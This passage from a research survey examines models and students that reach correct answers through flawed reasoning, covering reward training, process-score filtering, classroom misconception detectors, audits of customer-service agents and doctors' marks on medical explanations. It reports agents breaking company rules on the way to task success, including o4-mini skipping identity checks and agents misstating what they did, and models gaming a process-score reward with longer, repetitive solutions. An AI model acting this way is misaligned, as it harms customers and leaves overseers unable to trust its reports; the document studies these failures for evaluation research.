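Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse, even though the model learned to choose the right answer about equally often under both methods during training. Rewarding only the reasons led the model to give verdicts that didn't follow from them, since nothing in the reward connected the two.

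The check on these gains was only partly independent, because a Qwen model matched reasons during training and DeepSeek-R1 matched them afterwards using the same measure. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, consistency rose by only 0.014. Better evidence comes from JudgeBench, a separate test of choosing the better answer, where the larger model scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict-only reward. Rationale consistency also differs from validity, since a reason can be sound without appearing on the experts' list, and a model can list good reasons that did not influence its verdict.

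### Rubric rewards and their verifier

Training on process scores can also improve reasoning. Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem, designed to penalise their six types of flaw, and score sample solutions against it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these scores. They then used that model's scores, instead of a check on the final answer, as the reward for training another model of the same size.

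Verified Pass@1024 counts only correct answers whose reasoning Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the answer-only reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so much of the gain came from reaching more correct answers. The gap between the two metrics narrowed from 31 to 21 percentage points.

Gemini was not independent of the reward, because it wrote the rubrics and scored the reward model's training data before verifying the results. It is also more likely to accept at least one flawed solution when a model makes many attempts. In the comparison with human marks described earlier, Gemini passed about 3% of flawed solutions. If a model produced 50 flawed solutions with the correct answer to one problem, and Gemini's mistakes were independent, it would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of accepting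 at least one.

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and missing preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. These counts exclude any solution to which Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. The researchers did this to study flaws that the rubric could in principle correct, but it also excludes flaws that the rubric misses, which training on it would be expected to encourage. Such flaws may be fairly common, since 17.6% of solutions in the reward model's highest score band were flawed.

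Human marks are a more independent check. The comparison with Gemini included solutions from both trained models, so the same data can show how often each model's reasoning was flawed.

| | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with correct answers | 403 | 457 |
| Flawed, according to humans | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Sound, according to humans | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

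The rubric-trained model produced 21% more sound solutions, a worthwhile gain, but the flawed share of its correct answers was only about 4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's verdicts show almost no difference in that share. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the rubric-trained model correctly answered 139 different problems and the other model 121, and the additional problems were probably harder. Gemini didn't seem to favour the rubric-trained model, since it wrongly flagged about the same share of sound solutions from both models.

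It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model.

### Filtering solutions instead of rewarding a process score

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, combined process and answer checks in a way that gives a model less to exploit. Their method, PROF, still bases the reward only on the final answer, but uses a process reward model to choose which solutions to train on. The model attempts each problem several times. Among the attempts with correct answers, PROF keeps those whose steps the process reward model scores highest on average. It also keeps a similar number of wrong attempts where possible. One version picks these at random, and the other picks those with low step scores.

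The team also tested adding the process score to the answer reward, which is the more obvious approach. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Answer reward only | Process score added | PROF, wrong attempts at random | PROF, wrong attempts by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
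| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score lowered accuracy for all three models. Solutions grew longer and more repetitive, which raised their average step score. Under PROF, a high step score can help a correct solution pass the filter but can't earn a reward for a wrong answer. This limits the damage from a poor process reward model, although a flawed argument with a correct answer can still pass.

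How many flawed solutions get through depends on the filter. Claude judged that, before training, 26.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of these flawed solutions, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

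Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of correct answers from the model trained with the ordinary answer reward and 6% from the model trained with PROF. Claude had no part in the reward or the filter, which used a Qwen model, so this check was more independent than Gemini's. But it still relied on a language model, and the difference is small. Detecting a fall from 8% to 6% with 80% power would require about 2,500 independent solutions from each model, even if Claude made no mistakes.

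Ye and colleagues also report that continuations from PROF's steps reached the correct answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the problem set. This is weak evidence that the steps are valid, as with Math-Shepherd's labels.

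## Evidence from classrooms and working agents

Students, customer-service agents and medical models can also reach correct results through flawed steps. Their work rarely comes with a formal proof or a planted flaw, so researchers get ground truth from teachers' labels, company rules, doctors' assessments or other models. None of these is an exact measure of validity.

### Students with the right answer and the wrong idea

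Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, uses multiple-choice diagnostic questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) analyzes 20,964 student responses to 15 of these questions, each with a short written explanation. Expert raters had found flawed reasoning behind 343 correct answers, which is 1.6% of all responses and about 2.7% of the correct ones.

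In one question, students compute (−8) − (−5), which is −8 + 5 = −3. A student might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. For (−a) − (−b), with a and b positive, the correct answer is b − a, while the student's rule gives −|a − b|. The rule is right whenever a is at least as large as b, as it is here, but it gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Unlike cancelling matching digits, this rule fails on only about half of similar problems. A new question with random numbers would therefore often fail to reveal the misconception, so a teacher needs to choose one where a is smaller than b.

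This question produced 138 of the 343 flawed-but-correct answers. Another 107 came from a question that asks for A in A/10 = 9/15, so the two questions account for 71%. The question 2y = 24 produced almost none, because students who misunderstand equations don't usually get 12. The 71% is a share of the students' flawed-but-correct answers, not of the answers that detectors missed, although Imran and Bulathwela present it as showing where AI assessors fail.

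The label "misconception" is also broader than invalid reasoning. According to Imran and Bulathwela, students can get A = 6 by noticing that 9 − 3 = 6 or by cross-multiplying mechanically. Subtracting 3 works only by luck. Cross-multiplication works for every proportion, so a student who uses it without understanding ratios may need help but has still written valid steps.

### False alarms in the classroom

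Imran and Bulathwela tested detectors on 61 correct answers with flawed reasoning, all held out of training. T5, a small model trained on Eedi's labels, caught 57%, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 84%. Because such answers are rare, they estimate that Gemini would raise 4.3 false alarms for each true detection. That estimate appears to apply Gemini's 6% false-alarm rate to every response, including wrong answers, which an answer key would already catch. Among correct answers alone, the ratio is about 2.6.

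A follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), used the full test set and let the language models answer "needs clarification" when an explanation was too brief to judge. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and covers only correct answers.

| Detector | Flawed answers caught, of 61 | Sound answers flagged, of 2,221 | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Eedi's labels | 57.4% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
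| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 8.9% | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.6% | 18.0% | 7.8 |

The follow-up concludes that no detector will be accurate enough in the foreseeable future to work without a teacher. BERT's results don't fit that conclusion well, since about two-thirds of the answers it flagged were flawed. But it missed 26 of the 61 flawed answers, and it had trained on responses from the same 15-question dataset, so it could do much worse on new questions.

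Some of the labels are doubtful too. Gemma classified 7 of the 61 flawed answers as "needs clarification", and the human raters hadn't identified a specific misconception in most of these either. The explanations average only 16 words, and neither paper reports how often the raters agreed.

Giving Gemma a mark scheme lowered its false-alarm rate for students with sound reasoning from 25.4% to 18.0%, but did not help it catch more flawed answers.

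When a student's explanation is unclear, a teacher can also pose a similar problem on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer, such as (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela propose this approach and have generated some of these questions, but have not yet tried them with students.

Imran and Bulathwela tested whether the classroom results carry over to language models by running Gemini on PRM800K solutions that contained reasoning errors. Gemini detected 83% of the flawed solutions with a correct final answer and 93.5% of those with a wrong one. The gap is consistent with answer confirmation bias, although errors that leave the answer correct may also be harder to spot.

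In physics, *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) compared a language model with a human grader in judging whether students' claims, evidence and reasoning were all correct. Their mean kappa was 0.77 on 231 responses. Those responses include wrong claims, which are easier to reject, so agreement could be lower on correct claims with bad explanations.

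### Agents that break rules on the way to success

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a booking system. The benchmark τ-bench gives agents requests from simulated customers and scores the agents largely on whether the database ends in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a result a "corrupt success" if the agent completes the task but fails any of six further checks, which they call gates.

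| Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the company's rules |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules are accurate |
| Execution consistency | Its claims about what it did match its tool calls |
| Data faithfulness | The prices, dates and other details it reports match the records |
| User intent | It respects the customer's stated wishes |
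| Question fulfilment | It answers each direct question or explains why it can't |

GPT-5 judges each gate and marks it 1 or 0. The gated score is the product of these marks and the benchmark's own success mark, so one failed gate turns a success into a failure.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
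| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Applying the gates reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on retail tasks and sharply lowers measured reliability. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but on only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the gates.

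Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each agent, so false flags make little difference to the rates. But this check can't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed. GPT-5 was judging its own work as well as its competitors', and if it tends to miss the kinds of mistake it makes, its 27% rate is too low.

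Some violations involve bad reasoning, such as Mistral's arithmetic errors in refund calculations, but others, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, do not. The gates can also miss bad reasoning. An agent that misreads a fare rule but happens to issue the correct refund could pass every gate if it never mentions the rule to the customer. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect correct outputs reached through flawed reasoning unless it also records that reasoning.

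The benchmark itself produced a few lucky successes. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action but still got credit for the task.

### When a broken rule is only a matter of format

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a judge model to check whether the agent followed them. On a successor to τ-bench, 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet conversations with a perfect score (83%) contained at least one violation.

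Many of the violations had little to do with reasoning. AgentPex found 723 violations in all of Claude's conversations, successful or not, and in 449 (62%) the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't make any inference invalid. In another 11 cases, the agent did a calculation itself instead of using the required calculator, including one where it correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507.

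In one conversation, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones and got full marks on the benchmark. AgentPex flagged messages that combined text with tool calls, a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and the agent's failure to look up the reservations again afterwards. That final lookup was a step in a plan that AgentPex's own model had predicted, so skipping it did not clearly break the airline's rules.

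Other violations matter much more. OpenAI's o4-mini skipped required identity checks seven times, which is a security problem even if every customer was genuine. A single count of conversations with violations gives a skipped identity check the same weight as a message in the wrong format.

Sharma and colleagues checked 13 flagged violations by hand and found no false alarms. With so few cases, up to about 20% of such flags could still be wrong.

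### Small models marked by larger ones

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) uses other models' verdicts as ground truth. Advani had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions in grade-school mathematics, science and general knowledge. In one illustration, a model asked for 15% of 80 reaches the correct answer, 12, through two errors that cancel. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then miscalculates the product as 12 instead of 16.

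Three judge models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and a majority vote determined the step's final score. A solution's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average of its step scores. Advani counted a solution as flawed if its score was below 0.8, and reported that 50% to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model, had flawed reasoning.

The judges agreed with each other fairly well on a sample of 500 steps, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.657. But the comparison included no human marks, so it doesn't show that the judges were right. Advani chose the 0.8 threshold to balance catching flaws against raising false alarms, but doesn't say which independent labels were used to identify false alarms.

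Averaging also makes the label depend on the number of steps. With one wrong step, a four-step solution scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a six-step solution scores 0.83 and passes.

The rates are surprisingly high for easy problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the three models averaged 55%, whereas ProcessBench's human annotators found flaws in only 3.5% of correct-answer solutions. The two studies used different sets of models, and ProcessBench excluded about 30% of its candidate solutions because annotators disagreed. Even if the same proportion of GSM8K candidates had been excluded and all of them were flawed, the share would be only about 32%. The judges were probably stricter than the human annotators, and some of the judges' objections may have been wrong.

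Advani also trained a small classifier to predict the judges' labels from a numerical summary of the text and features such as the number of steps. It reached an F1 of 0.86, which shows that it can reproduce the judges' labels on similar solutions, but not that it can follow an argument.

### Does the reasoning point to the answer in every language?

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs no reference solution. They collected about 65,000 answers from six models to multiple-choice questions in six languages, mainly on history, politics and general facts. They translated the reasoning into English and removed the final answer. A judge model, Llama-4-Scout, read the question and the reasoning and inferred which option the reasoning supported. They counted the reasoning as inconsistent with the answer if the judge chose a different option from the model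 or couldn't decide.

The paper's main finding is that inconsistency was at least twice as common in languages that don't use the Latin script. This pattern is weaker for correct answers when the published rates are averaged over the six models.

| Language | Inconsistent, correct answers | Inconsistent, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 1.3% | 13.9% |
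| Arabic | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 7.9% | 22.5% |

For correct answers, only Korean stands out. Translation errors could be part of the reason, since the team manually checked 30 Spanish answers and no Korean ones.

The judge may also have used its own knowledge to pick the correct option, which would lower the inconsistency rate for correct answers and raise it for wrong ones. In a published example about population growth, the reasoning is against option A and for D, but the judge decided it supported A.

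Two human annotators agreed on the inferred answer 80% of the time (kappa 0.7), but they agreed less on whether the reasoning was logically coherent (kappa 0.39). The judge matched the human consensus on 15 of 24 cases, so it can't reliably measure rates of 1% or 2%.

Even a perfect judge would detect only some flawed reasoning this way, because an invalid argument passes as long as it clearly points to the chosen option. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would pass.

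### Doctors' marks on correct diagnoses

In medical studies, doctors can mark the explanation separately from the diagnosis. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) showed a heart attack. An emergency physician and a cardiologist then reviewed a sample of the explanations, including those for 20 correct verdicts from each model. They first worked independently, with agreement (kappa) of 0.76 and 0.67 for the two models, and then resolved their disagreements.

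Two of GPT-4o's 40 explanations were fully correct, so at least 18 of its 20 correct verdicts had explanations with errors. For Gemini, 12 of 37 explanations were fully correct, so at least 8 of its 20 correct verdicts had faulty explanations. These models were poor at the task, and a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck. Gemini diagnosed a heart attack in about 94% of the patients who were not having one, so it would have been right about most real heart attacks even if it had ignored the recording.

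Stronger models on a harder exam made fewer such mistakes. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, had two radiologists rate how well four models described the medical images in 94 questions. The radiologists didn't know which model had written each response, and their kappa for these ratings was 0.65. The study doesn't report the ratings for correct answers separately. But GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and 34 poorly rated descriptions, so at least 15 of the poor descriptions came with correct answers.

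| Model | Correct answers | Poorly rated descriptions | Minimum number with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | 11 |

One question concerned a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst that contained a lump resembling cancer. All four models chose the correct diagnosis, a benign endometriotic cyst. GPT-5.1 and Claude did not mention the lump, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the lump was probably harmless.

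GPT-5.1 may not have based its answers on its poor image descriptions. It answered 73 of the 94 questions correctly without any images, only two fewer than with them, so it may often have worked from the written case history and then described an image it had barely used. That would make the explanation unfaithful, even if the history was enough to justify the diagnosis.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a much closer connection between diagnosis and reasoning. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores never differed by 3 points or more. This agreement doesn't rule out superficial pattern matching, though the paper concludes that it does. The reasoning score rewards explanations that match an expert panel's, and a model that guessed the diagnosis can still find the evidence doctors would normally cite for it.

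Doctors' marks also depend on the doctor. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, physicians in nine specialties answered questions themselves and marked the model's explanations. Those who answered more questions correctly also found more flawed explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The model's reasoning may have been flawed more often in some specialties than in others, but weaker physicians may also have missed flaws.
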